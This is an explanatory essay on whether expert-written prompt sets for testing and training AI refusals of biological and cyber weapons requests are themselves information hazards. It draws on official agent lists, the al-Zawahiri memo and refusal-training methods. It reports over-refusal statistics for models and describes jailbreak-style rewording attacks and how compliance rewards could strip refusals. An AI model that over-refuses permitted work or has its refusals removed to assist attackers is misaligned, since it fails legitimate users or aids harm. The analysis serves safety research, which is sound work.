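# Are lists of expert weapons-relevant questions themselves information hazards?

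## How a question can give away dangerous information

An information hazard is a risk of harm that arises from spreading true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its usual definition in 2011, and researchers in biosecurity, which deals with the misuse and accidental release of dangerous organisms, adopted it. The same concern now applies to the lists of questions that developers use to train AI models to refuse dangerous requests and to test whether they do.

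Developers want large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, to decline requests for help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. They need examples to train a model to decline and to test whether it does. A prompt is a request to a model, and a prompt set is a list of prompts, without answers, used to train or test a model. An answer key contains the correct answers or a rubric for grading the model's answers. Refusal data are the examples developers use to train a model to decline.

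A model that refuses only crude requests may still help someone who writes like a scientist, so the most realistic test prompts come from experts. For *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a test of biological refusals from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, 15 specialists with doctorates wrote 542 prompts by hand. They varied tone, length and directness so that a model could not pass by reacting to alarming words alone.

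Marshall and colleagues score a response as a refusal if it withholds the substance of what the user requested. A full answer with a warning still counts as an answer. Over-refusal is declining a request that the model should have answered, such as a student's question about how vaccines work. A test has to measure both refusal and over-refusal, since a model that declined everything would score perfectly on the dangerous prompts. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the prompts it should have refused but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6% of the dangerous prompts, a clear case of a permissive model, meaning one that answers most requests that other models refuse.

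### Data, ideas and attention

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. The definition excludes false information, however harmful. A risk can meet the definition before anyone has misused the information.

Bostrom sorts information hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, without that detail. His example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Even just demonstrating that something can be done may help, because others then know that their efforts can succeed.

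The third form, the attention hazard, matters most for lists of questions. It is the risk that pointing at a dangerous idea directs people to it, even if the idea was already public. Bostrom reasons that there are countless ways of doing harm, so an adversary faces a "vast search task" in finding the one that suits his goals. Anyone who points to a few especially potent ways shortens that search. The better defenders concentrate on the gravest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions become to an attacker. A good prompt set carries this risk because it is meant to concentrate on those vulnerabilities.

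Bostrom also warns that trying to conceal an idea can backfire. An adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable, and banning a book often attracts more readers. His example is *Spycatcher*, by his account a rather dull book, which became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. His typology shows that a question could be hazardous, but he expressly leaves aside how common or serious the various hazards are.

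Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, went some way towards estimating that size. They argue that for a piece of information to be highly risky, it must add significantly to the capacity for harm that widely available sources already give. Writers on AI safety call a person's added capacity uplift. Knowledge in a model does not translate directly into uplift for a person. Marshall and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory virology tasks with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. The trial found no statistically significant uplift overall, though it found signs of some on individual subtasks. So many participants in both groups failed to finish the whole workflow that the trial could have missed a modest effect.

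Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. A piece is less hazardous when more of the other pieces are unknown, and the hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous because knowing it removes most of the difficulty. That piece may be tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up at the bench and seldom write down, rather than an experimental result. A bottleneck is a step at which an attempt is likely to fail without special knowledge or skill. Defenders also look for bottlenecks. According to *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies*, a framework that the US National Academies devised for judging the risks of synthetic biology helps its users identify "bottlenecks and barriers". A defender's list of bottlenecks would also interest an attacker.

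The hazard also depends on who the likely adversaries are. If they are few and highly sophisticated, Lewis and colleagues think people can share easily discovered information widely, since those adversaries probably have it or will soon find it. If there are many unsophisticated adversaries, even an easy insight may be worth guarding, because many of them would never reach it alone. So a question that any expert would think of may still be hazardous to share.

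Much biological knowledge is also dual-use, or useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes, and Lewis and colleagues say that no clear line marks off a purely harmful portion. They cite research on how H5N1 bird flu might become transmissible between mammals. The findings could help public health officials recognise a dangerous strain in nature, but they could also help somebody make one. Prompts pose the same problem, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may send a model the same words. A developer who trains the model to refuse the attacker will to some degree fail the researcher.

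### What a question carries without its answer

A question can convey information even without an answer, because it can presuppose that something is true. By Belnap and Steel's definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*, a question presupposes a statement if the statement has to be true for the question to have a true answer. For example, "Who was the President of the USA in 1978?" presupposes that the country had exactly one president that year, and someone who knew nothing about American government could learn this from the question alone.

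A statement's presuppositions remain when it is turned into a question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) contains the example "It's the knave that stole the tarts." Somebody who asks whether it's the knave that stole the tarts doesn't claim that the knave is guilty, but still conveys that there is a knave and that somebody stole the tarts. Hearers tend to adjust what they take to be known so that the presupposition fits, which linguists call accommodation. They can be wrong to do so, since there may be no knave, so a question is only as reliable a source as the person who wrote it.

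Why-questions are especially revealing. In the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's theory, a why-question contrasts its topic with a set of alternatives. "Why does the dough collapse when it is shaped, rather than when it is mixed?" presupposes that the dough collapses at shaping, that it does not collapse at mixing, and that some relevant reason exists. A reader struggling with the whole process learns where the trouble is, which stage to leave alone, and that there is a cause worth looking for. How-questions can work similarly. When an expert asks how bakers get a certain crust, the wording implies that they do get it, which is a small example of Bostrom's demonstration of possibility.

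A question can convey more than it presupposes. When an expert could have written about any of a hundred steps and chose one, that choice is evidence of what the expert thinks is important, even if the wording doesn't assert it. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* covers work by formal semanticists on what they call attentive content, the power of a sentence such as "Bill might come for dinner" to draw attention to a possibility without settling whether it holds. Drawing attention in this way is enough to create an attention hazard.

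A question can also reveal ignorance. The philosopher John Searle distinguished real questions, which ask for information, from exam questions, which ask someone to show what they know. When specialists ask one another a real question, an outsider learns what they do not yet know. That could discourage an attacker, or show him where a discovery would catch defenders unprepared. An exam question with an answer key implies that somebody has the answer. Expert-written refusal prompts have features of both kinds, because the writer usually poses as someone who is stuck but draws on expert knowledge of where people get stuck.

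A list of questions can reveal priorities that no single question shows, but only to a reader who knows how to look for them. In August 1941 the Abwehr, German military intelligence, sent Dusko Popov to the United States to set up a spy network. The National Archives' *Dusko Popov, codename Tricycle* confirms that Popov was a double agent who had reported his recruitment to the British. He carried about three pages of questions, according to Defense Media Network, and one whole page dealt with the defences in and around Pearl Harbor. One question about the harbour would have meant little, but a page out of three suggests a priority. Sir John Masterman, in a 1972 book quoted in a letter to The New York Review of Books, wrote that the list "contained a sombre but unregarded warning" of the Japanese attack. Masterman was writing with hindsight, however, and although the Americans had the list,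 nobody drew that conclusion in time.

### Twenty steps in a baking recipe

A question can give away a measurable amount of information even if nobody answers it. Suppose a baking recipe has 20 steps, beginners fail at exactly one of them, and a reader has no idea which. For the reader, each step has a 1/20 probability of being the one. An experienced baker then writes, "Why does step 7 fail?" If the reader trusts the baker, the question narrows 20 equally likely possibilities to one. The reader has gained log2(20), or about 4.3 bits, where one bit is the information that halves the number of equally likely possibilities.

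How much a reader learns from the question depends on what they already believed. A reader who thought step 7 was to blame with probability p gains log2(1/p) bits. That is one bit if they thought the odds were even (p = 1/2) and zero if they already knew (p = 1).

The expected gain also depends on the writer. If the baker names the right step only 80% of the time and otherwise names one of the other 19 with equal probability, the gain drops to about 2.75 bits. If the writer is a novice who picks steps at random, it is zero. Expert authors are a special concern because the same sentence carries more information when its writer knows the subject.

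The amount of information can grow quickly when questions are collected in a list. If three of the 20 steps are troublesome, there are 1,140 possible sets of three, so a list with questions about only those three conveys about 10.2 bits. A longer list with one question about every step would convey nothing about which steps fail, because it doesn't single any out.

Bits measure how much uncertainty a hint removes, but not how useful the hint is. A reader without an oven gains the same 4.3 bits but can't use them. A reader with an oven who tested the steps one at a time would need about ten trial bakes on average, so the hint saves perhaps two weeks of failed bakes. If each trial took months and used scarce materials, the same number of bits would be far more useful. The reader would still have to work out why step 7 fails and how to fix it.

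### Four levels of detail

People arguing about publishing prompts often misunderstand each other because one side is thinking of a broad heading and the other of an exact wording. To avoid this confusion, we can distinguish four levels of specificity, again using the recipe as the example.

The topic is the general subject, here baking bread.

The theme is a group of related problems within it, such as trouble with kneading and rising, which covers steps 5 to 9 of this recipe.

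The full prompt is the request as written, with its circumstances: why the dough collapses at step 7 in a cold kitchen.

The answer is the explanation and the remedy.

Someone who has read the recipe learns nothing about the failing step from the topic. The theme cuts the candidates from 20 to five, which gives 2 bits of information, and the full prompt supplies the remaining 2.3 bits. In this example, the theme alone reveals nearly half of what the full prompt gives away.

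Marshall and colleagues arrange BioTIER in a similar way, dividing broad risk sets into themes, then categories, then single prompts. They name one theme only by a code, "anonymized for safety", after most of the 52 models they tested had answered every prompt in it. Even a bland theme name may become sensitive when it appears beside a test result, because the two together would show readers where models fail to refuse.

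### The case for publishing and the case for withholding

People who favor publishing expert prompt sets argue that the methods, quantities and remedies are in the answers, which a prompt set doesn't include. A hint about where an attempt fails helps only someone who doesn't already know it and is able to use it. Most readers with the skill to use such a hint already know it, and most who don't know it lack the skill, the equipment and the other knowledge they would need. In this view, publication also has definite benefits, because outsiders can check a developer's claims and small developers who could never hire 15 specialists can make their models safer. That matters to everyone, since an attacker refused by one model can try another.

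On this view, secrecy can also do harm, and Lewis and colleagues give an example. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins seemed unable to neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence, which limited how many groups could work on a countermeasure. When other laboratories eventually received strains of the organism, their results contradicted the original claims about the antitoxins, so withholding the sequence had delayed the correction of an error. Advocates of publication can also object that withholding is what is known in computer security as "security through obscurity", which means relying on a defence's details staying secret instead of on its strength once they are known. They can argue that a model is not safe if its safety depends on nobody having seen the test questions.

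Those who favour withholding expert prompt sets argue that the sets are valuable to developers because specialists have picked out the most important requests from an enormous field, which an attacker would otherwise have to do. In their view, dividing readers into experts who already know the questions and novices who cannot act on them overlooks a large group of people who have some training and a laboratory but don't know what to ask. Leaving out the answers also protects less than it used to, because a permissive model may supply them. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave substantive responses to 379 of the 398 BioTIER prompts that a model should refuse. Marshall and colleagues did not grade those responses for accuracy, so the figure is an upper limit on how many useful answers a user could obtain. Still, if answers are becoming easier to get, knowing what to ask becomes a larger share of what an attacker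 lacks.

Releasing a question set is also irreversible, whereas a group that withholds one can still release it later. Lewis and colleagues hold that uncertainty about the degree of a hazard is usually a reason for caution, since underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. They also point to options between full openness and full secrecy, such as checking who gets access and not publicising a means of misuse that others could infer. Advocates of withholding can therefore argue that vetted developers could get most of the benefits of a shared test while everyone else is denied the list. Lewis and colleagues also mention historical cases of attention hazards, in which public alarm about a weapon prompted an adversary to pursue it.

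Both sides can accept that questions carry information and that this information is worthless to many readers. They disagree about how many people could act on an expert's question but would not have thought of it themselves, and about how much protection the public loses when developers and outside researchers cannot see the list.

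## Official lists of dangerous experiments and agents

Public bodies faced a similar choice long before AI developers did. They had to specify which biology was dangerous in order to control it, and they published the lists. A committee of American scientists listed dangerous types of experiment, the US government listed germs and toxins that laboratories may hold only under strict rules, and a group of countries listed goods that need an export licence.

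### Seven classes of experiment

The seven "Experiments of Concern" come from the National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report after the committee's chairman, the geneticist Gerald Fink. They are experiments that would:

1. show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
2. make a microbe resistant to useful drugs;
3. make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent;
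4. make a pathogen spread more easily;
5. change which species a pathogen infects;
6. help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection;
7. make it possible to use a biological agent or toxin as a weapon.

The Fink committee wanted scientists to use the list themselves. American institutions doing genetic engineering already had about 400 biosafety committees, which checked proposed experiments for the risk of accidents but not of misuse. Under the plan, as the National Academies described it, a researcher would mark on the usual form whether a project fell into one of the seven classes. The local committee would then weigh the project's benefits against its dangers and pass hard cases to a federal advisory committee. Researchers who had never heard of the classes could not fill in the form, and most life scientists had given biological weapons little thought since the early 1970s. The Fink committee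 therefore called awareness among researchers the "key initial filter". It conceded that the list would not stop a determined attacker.

The committee also refused to let the classes become a category of "sensitive but unclassified" research. It thought vague restrictions would frighten scientists away from biodefence, which would do more harm than the accidental publication of a dangerous result. It was more troubled by the methods sections of scientific papers. Cutting them would stop other scientists from challenging the results, but printing them in full might help a weapons programme. It left journals to deal with that problem voluntarily, using their own judgement.

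The seven classes are themes on the baking example's four-level scale of detail. Each gets a line or two and a brief example. None of the examples gives a procedure, and most name only a microbe or a type of change, though one names a specific gene and the bacterium that would receive it, which is closer to a full prompt. In the text around the list, the committee wrote that the experiments were already feasible or soon would be, that some had been part of past weapons research, and that it had tried to leave out improbable scenarios. Readers therefore learn something they couldn't from the list alone, that experts had separated the plausible dangers from the fanciful ones. The classes have since appeared well beyond the report, including in open teaching material such as the Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0*.

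### Lists that laboratories and exporters must follow

The Select Agent list has the force of law. Congress passed the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act in 2002, and according to the CDC, the US public health agency, detailed requirements for anyone who holds, uses or transfers a listed agent followed that December. Laboratories must register and secure the listed agents they hold. They can't do this without knowing what is on the list, so the government could not have kept it secret and still expected them to comply.

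*HHS select agents and toxins*, in the online edition of the federal regulations (eCFR), contains the health department's part of the list, which had 36 entries in August 2026. The Federal Select Agent Program's *HHS and USDA Select Agents and Toxins* (2025) combines it with the agriculture department's lists of threats to animals and plants. The stated reason for listing an agent is that it could pose a severe threat, and most entries are only a name.

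Even so, the regulation contains more information than names. It marks nine of its 36 entries with an asterisk for Tier 1, which brings additional requirements. A reader can use the asterisks to narrow the agents of most concern to the government from 36 to nine, a gain of 2 bits. The regulation also exempts small quantities of toxins, with limits from 1 mg for one toxin to 10,000 mg for others, which gives a rough order of concern. The entry for one family of toxins includes a pattern of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins.

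Regulators include these details so that somebody with a small vial in a freezer can tell whether the law applies to it. A chemist can use the amino-acid pattern to recognise a controlled substance, but not to learn how to make one or what usually goes wrong.

The Australia Group's lists serve exporters. The group is an informal arrangement of 42 states and the European Union that began in 1985, after a United Nations investigation of chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq war. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann 2025) recounts that the investigation found some of the chemicals and equipment had come from Western countries. Members agree on common lists and require licences under their own laws. The Australia Group's *Background Paper*, which dates from when the group had about 30 members, stresses that companies and research institutes should not accidentally supply a weapons programme. To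 avoid that, an exporter must know which orders should make it suspicious.

Publishing the lists also extends the controls to countries outside the group. The WTO's *International export regulations and controls* notes that the group offers its lists to non-members, industry and universities as a guide for their own controls. The group also publishes the factors it considers when adding an item. Brockmann argues this helps outsiders anticipate changes and comment on them.

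The group added biological agents in the early 1990s. IDSA (2008), an Indian defence research institute, counts 61 entries in the first biological list, published in 1992. The Australia Group's *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2026) has 103, not counting a short "warning list" of organisms that deserve caution. Many of the 103 are livestock diseases, and a list this long does little to help an attacker choose an agent.

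A few of the notes reveal more than the names do. According to one, an organism is on the warning list, even though it is found everywhere, because past weapons programmes acquired it. A reader can learn from this what earlier weapons makers thought worth having. Another note defines making an organism more harmful in terms of properties that largely match the Fink classes. The Australia Group also publishes a handbook for officials who have to apply the lists, with introductions to biological weapons and the listed pathogens.

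### The al-Zawahiri memo

The best-known evidence that public warnings can attract attackers is a message of 15 April 1999, apparently written by Ayman al-Zawahiri, then Osama bin Laden's deputy, to Muhammad Atef, al-Qaeda's military chief. Al-Zawahiri had been reading a book about chemical and biological weapons. Although such weapons were extremely dangerous, he wrote, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". The enemy had done this, in his account, by warning again and again how easy it was to make them from ordinary materials. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* reproduces the message in a long extract from Alan Cullison's article "Inside al-Qaeda's Hard Drive" (The Atlantic, September 2004).

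The message came to light by chance when Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter covering the war in Afghanistan, bought two used computers for $1,100 to replace a smashed laptop (ArtsJournal, 2004). Thieves had taken them from al-Qaeda's central office in Kabul the night before the city fell in November 2001, and al-Zawahiri had been the main user of the desktop. The Combating Terrorism Center, relying on the seller's account, says the computers came from Atef's office.

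The same sentence was in print well before the Atlantic article. The Journal first reported on the files on 31 December 2001. A blog post from that day, USS Clueless' *Giving the terrorists ideas* (2001), quotes press coverage with the same wording and describes the memo as "apparently written by" al-Zawahiri. According to Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files*, the Journal said US officials had confirmed that the files were authentic. The wording is therefore well attested, though every version comes from the same hard drive.

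Al-Zawahiri did not say which warnings he meant. The Combating Terrorism Center suggests a television appearance in November 1997 by William Cohen, then US defence secretary, who held up a five-pound bag of sugar and claimed that the same amount of anthrax could kill half of Washington. In WNYC Studios' *Al-Qaeda Computer* (2002), Peter Klein, a producer of the programme 60 Minutes, said that the enemy was himself and the other reporters who covered bioterrorism. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, instead traced al-Qaeda's interest to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway.

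There are also reasons to doubt that Western warnings started the group's interest in such weapons. Its formal structure had included a committee on weapons of mass destruction since the early 1990s, and bin Laden called acquiring them a religious duty in 1998. According to Harmouch (2026), the leaders had treated this as an obligation for years before the attacks of September 2001. Al-Zawahiri was also trying to interest a colleague in a project, and the enemy's fear was a good argument for it. His sentence is strong evidence of how he explained his interest but weaker evidence of its cause.

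He also found further reading through the book. He attached references to articles in three scientific journals and to three other books, and asked Atef to find someone who could obtain them. But he did not think reading would be enough. He wrote that the "fastest, safest, and cheapest way" was to look for a specialist.

### What al-Qaeda achieved

The programme began in May 1999, a month after the memo, with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, al-Qaeda recruited a Pakistani microbiologist, Abdur Rauf Ahmed, who travelled to Europe to look for vaccines and a disease-causing strain of anthrax. He obtained neither and complained about money. Al-Zawahiri dropped him in 2000 and turned to Yazid Sufaat, a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree, who continued the work in a laboratory in Kandahar. The group abandoned the laboratory when the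 US-led intervention began in October 2001, and Malaysian police arrested Sufaat in December.

Some accounts credit the group with more progress, though none describes a finished weapon. The Deccan Herald carried a report that al-Qaeda had achieved both of its aims, a weapons laboratory and deadly strains of anthrax. OODA Loop, a security news site, relayed a claim from 2003 that the group was close to a workable production plan. A US commission concluded in 2005 that the programme had been further ahead than American intelligence first estimated. The Combating Terrorism Center's account of failure is better documented, because it draws on Ahmed's own letters and on interviews with intelligence officers who took part in the arrests, but it is firmer about Ahmed than about Sufaat's later work.

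Aum Shinrikyo had far more money and equipment than al-Qaeda and still obtained only a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax. Both groups lacked the materials and skilled people they needed, and could not have gotten either from a warning on television.

### How much the memo and the lists can prove

The memo is evidence that attention hazards are real, but not that the attention gave al-Qaeda any capability. Al-Zawahiri also drew a partly wrong conclusion from the warnings, since the weapons proved much harder to make than he had understood. A description that exaggerates how easy an attack would be may attract people more effectively than an accurate one.

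The memo also gives little support to the claim that official lists are hazardous. By April 1999 the Australia Group had been publishing its biological list for about seven years, yet al-Zawahiri believed that his group had learned of the weapons from repeated expressions of alarm. He may have seen the list and not mentioned it, but the simpler explanation is that a technical annex for customs officials reaches fewer potential attackers than a defence secretary using a bag of sugar to illustrate the danger. How prominently people publicise a danger may therefore matter as much as whether the information is public.

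The lists have been public for decades, and nobody in these accounts traces an attack to one. This is some evidence that the lists are fairly safe, but an attacker who got an idea from a list would have no reason to record it. Investigators know what al-Zawahiri wrote only because a looter sold a computer to a journalist. If lists had inspired ten people to attempt an attack, and each had a 5% chance of leaving a record that somebody later found, there would still be about a 60% chance that nobody found any. The absence of known cases is therefore much stronger evidence against frequent, successful misuse than against a few failed attempts.

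The benefits are hard to measure too. The Australia Group concedes in its *Background Paper* that the effectiveness of its measures "cannot be established in an absolute manner". It is more confident that it has made companies aware of the risk, and it believes controls on chemicals forced some buyers to use less efficient production routes. Governments have kept publishing the lists without a precise estimate of either the harm or the benefit, because the controls could not work if the lists were secret.

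### From a class of work to a particular obstacle

Official lists are published because thousands of laboratories and exporters have to follow them. That reason doesn't apply to prompt sets, since a developer can run a refusal test without showing the questions to anyone outside. Developers could also publish the general categories they test without releasing any prompts, and some have built their categories from these same official lists. The official lists are therefore a good precedent for publishing categories but a much weaker one for publishing the prompts under them.

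An entry on an official list names a thing or a goal, while a realistic expert prompt may describe somebody who already has the thing, is pursuing the goal and has run into a particular obstacle. In the baking example, an official list would say that sourdough is a controlled bread, perhaps with an exact definition, and the expert's prompt would ask why the dough collapses at step 7. Al-Zawahiri had the equivalent of the list entry in 1999 and knew that he still needed a specialist. A specialist's prompt contains a little of the expertise he was looking for, but far less than a specialist in the laboratory would provide.

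The difference isn't always a reason for secrecy. Al-Zawahiri was drawn in by the claim that the weapons were simple to make, and a collection of questions about failed attempts suggests that they are hard to make. It might discourage a casual reader but help a trained one who was stuck where those attempts failed. Many test prompts, though, are general questions about a listed agent and reveal hardly more than the list does, so the record of the official lists is a reasonable guide to their risk. That record is a poor guide to the risk of prompts that depend on laboratory experience, because the official lists contain almost nothing of that kind.

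## Training models to refuse with prompts alone

One argument for publishing expert prompts is that developers need examples of dangerous requests, but not the answers, to train a model to refuse. Whether this is true depends on the training method.

A bakery that treats its sourdough recipe as a trade secret might want its chatbot to refuse when somebody asks why the dough collapses at step 7, but to keep telling customers which loaves contain nuts. The bakery could use the question about step 7 in any of the main training methods.

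### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer collects examples of good responses and adjusts the model to make them more likely. The training minimises a quantity called the loss. For a refusal, it is

loss = −log p(refusal | prompt)

where p(refusal | prompt) is the probability that the model gives the refusal after reading the prompt. The bakery needs the question and a sentence such as "I can't discuss our recipes." If the model starts out giving that sentence a probability of 1%, the loss is about 4.6 (using natural logarithms), and it falls to 0.7 when the probability reaches 50%. The formula has no place for the reason the dough collapses. Training still makes the model less likely to explain it, because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one and a likelier refusal leaves less for the others.

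Developers can train a model to refuse without writing the refusals themselves. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) put an instruction before each harmful prompt telling the model that the prompt was harmful and that it should refuse. They collected the model's responses, discarded any that a safety filter judged unsafe, and trained the model on the rest, with the instruction removed. For harmless prompts, they used the model's ordinary answers. *EOPSA* (2026) describes a related method, in which a "teacher" receives each question with a hidden hint either to refuse it or to answer it fully. In both methods, the developer only needs to know which prompts are harmful.

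However, training on stock refusals can teach a model to refuse harmless prompts too. Lee and colleagues compared their method, ThinkSafe, with direct refusal training, which skips the model's reasoning, on the smallest of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Direct refusal training cut harmful responses on one standard test from 68% to 44%, but raised refusals of harmless prompts from 5% to 84%. ThinkSafe cut harmful responses to 40% and raised refusals of harmless prompts only to 6%. Improving the refusal data therefore required better refusals and a supply of harmless prompts, but no hazardous answers.

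### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For refusal training, the loss is

loss = −log σ(β [log(p(refusal | prompt) / p₀(refusal | prompt)) − log(p(rejected | prompt) / p₀(rejected | prompt))])

Here p₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the model from before training, β sets how strongly the comparison counts, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first ratio measures how much more likely the refusal has become, and the second is the same measure for the rejected answer. Before training, both ratios are 1, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. With β = 1, doubling the refusal's probability and halving the rejected answer's would lower the loss to about 0.22.

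The bakery now needs a third piece of text, a rejected answer that explains the collapse. If the subject were a pathogen, that answer could be exactly what the bakery's counterpart wants to keep from the public. So this method does need hazardous answers in its training data.

Training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses doesn't require anyone to publish the harmful ones. A developer can give the prompts to a model that has had no refusal training, keep its answers on a private server as the rejected half of each pair, and delete them afterwards. The answers probably don't have to be correct either, since each pair contrasts helping with refusing, and a mistaken answer still shows an attempt to help. For harmless prompts, the useful answer is preferred and an unnecessary refusal is rejected.

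### Reinforcement learning with a grader

In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies prompts, the model writes its own responses, and a grader scores them. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaAlign*, reduced the material to a list of prompts, each with a label of harmful or harmless. Their aim was to maximise the average reward over the prompts and over the responses the model writes to them. The safety part of the reward is

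harmful prompt: R = aF + bV

harmless prompt: R = aF − bV

F is 1 if the response has the required format, which is some reasoning about safety followed by an answer, and V is 1 if the answer is a refusal. Otherwise they are 0. The weights a and b are fixed. A simple program determines V by comparing the answer with a list of common refusal phrases. A separate model adds a reward for helpful answers to harmless prompts. The calculation doesn't require a correct answer to a harmful prompt.

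Suppose the bakery's chatbot answers the question about step 7 eight times, refusing twice and explaining six times. If a refusal scores 1 and an explanation scores 0, the average is 0.25. Training makes the refusals more likely because they score above the average, and makes the explanations less likely because they score below it. The explanations existed only briefly on the bakery's computers, and nobody had to check whether they were right.

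Zhang and colleagues report that fewer than 200 training steps were enough for large gains. On a small Qwen2.5 model, training cut the success rate of an automated attack that rewords requests until a model complies from 68% to 5%. The trained model also answered slightly more of the harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. On a larger model, the attack's success rate fell from 44% to 0.2%, but the share of these harmless questions the model answered also fell, from 96% to 93%. The models had 3 to 7 billion parameters, and the researchers lacked the computing power to test bigger ones.

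A model that almost never refuses gives the grader almost nothing to reward. If it refuses 1% of the time, a batch of eight responses has only about an 8% chance of containing a refusal. Many developers therefore start with a short round of supervised fine-tuning, which may use answers. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) say that for the reinforcement stage "we only curate prompts and no reasoning or answer traces". But they first trained their model on about 3,600 responses that another model, DeepSeek-R1, had written to 1,000 harmful prompts. They wanted examples of reasoning and did not require every response to be safe. Publishing the data from that first round would mean publishing answers as well as prompts.

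When Kim and colleagues trained a model only on harmful prompts, it learned to give short refusals to everything, including harmless questions. They fixed this by adding ordinary requests and requests that only sound dangerous.

The grader can also reintroduce hazardous information. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that rewards a model for helping as far as it safely can, rather than for refusal itself. The training penalises unsafe responses by severity, using a written specification for each category of risk. A program can recognise "I can't comply", but judging how dangerous a partial answer is takes knowledge of the subject. A detailed grading guide for biology might have to name the facts that a response must leave out, which would make it close to an answer key. The developer could keep such a guide private, but it would be harder to do without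 than model answers, which aren't needed when the developer only wants refusals.

### Filters that read prompts and filters that read answers

Many developers also pair the model with a classifier, a separate program that labels text as harmful or harmless. One kind checks the user's prompt before the model responds. To train it, the bakery would need labeled questions, and the loss is −log q(correct label | prompt), where q is the classifier's estimated probability. The other kind checks what the model has written. To train it, the bakery would normally need examples of text that reveals the recipe and text that doesn't.

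Output classifiers are useful because some harm doesn't show in the prompt. Scam2Prompt, a public set of coding requests, consists of innocent-looking tasks that may lead a model to put links to scam websites in its code, so a filter that reads only the request has little evidence of the harm. Prompt filters can also block harmless work. In *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody (2026) asked five models only to sort 6,675 prompts into two types, but one model's hosting service rejected 123 of them. Young and Moody attribute the rejections to a filter that screened the text before it reached the model.

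Some of the prompts-only methods depend on an output classifier that another developer built. Lee and colleagues used Meta's Llama Guard to discard unsafe responses, and Kim and colleagues used a moderation service to score answers to harmful prompts. Whoever trained those classifiers needed harmful text, so these methods still depend on it indirectly. A developer can avoid this by using a general-purpose model to judge answers against a written policy, though the model may miss what makes an answer on a specialised subject dangerous. Zhang and colleagues' phrase-matching program needed no harmful text.

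The table separates what each method uses in training from what a public dataset has to contain for other developers to use the method.

| Method | Used in training | Needed in a public dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts and refusals | Prompts labelled harmful or harmless |
| Direct preference optimisation | Prompts, refusals and rejected answers | Prompts labelled harmful or harmless |
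| Reinforcement learning | Prompts, the model's own responses and a grader | Prompts labelled harmful or harmless |
| Prompt classifier | Prompts and labels | Prompts labelled harmful or harmless |
| Output classifier | Harmful and harmless answers, with labels | Prompts, if developers can generate and label answers themselves |

If two laboratories privately generate the missing text from the same prompts, they will produce different rejected answers, so neither can reproduce the other's result exactly. Training an output classifier also requires someone to label the answers, and in a field such as virology that person must be a specialist. A dataset that included answers would spare each developer this work, but it would also make an attacker's work easier.

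### A prompt bank for malicious code

*A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, a May 2026 paper by Richard Young and Gregory Moody of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, describes a collection built on this principle. The final collection contains 1,554 requests for working malicious software but no programs that a model wrote in reply.

Young and Moody took the requests from four sets published by other researchers, totalling 17,175 prompts. Removing duplicates, disguised rewordings and prompts that plainly didn't ask for code left 3,133. Five language models from different companies then labelled each one as a request for code or a request for knowledge. A program that steals passwords would be code, for example, and an explanation of how such programs work would be knowledge. At least three of the five models had to agree. After a final quality check, they had their 1,554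 code requests, and they kept 388 knowledge requests for comparison.

The five model judges agreed well, scoring 0.876 on the 2,488 prompts they all labelled, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. No people labelled the prompts as a check, so the figure doesn't show whether the models were right. In *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody extended the bank to eight source sets and 4,748 code requests and replaced four of the five judges. The new panel gave the same label as the old one to 94% of the prompts that both saw.

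Young and Moody released the bank partly because earlier tests mixed the two kinds of request in different proportions, so researchers could not compare refusal rates across them. A single average would hide the difference if a model refused to explain malicious software but wrote it on request. With a shared, sorted set, researchers wouldn't each have to devise their own selection rules. Young and Moody also argue that security depends on open discussion of vulnerabilities, and that a model which refuses to explain them hampers teaching and defence.

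The bank's terms of use permit three uses: measuring refusals, researching how to train models to refuse, and studying how refusal works inside a model. They forbid using the bank for attacks, evading safety filters, or training models to write more malicious code. The last prohibition addresses a weakness in the prompts-only argument. If prompts and a grader are enough to teach a model to refuse, someone who rewards compliance instead may be able to use the same prompts to remove its refusals.

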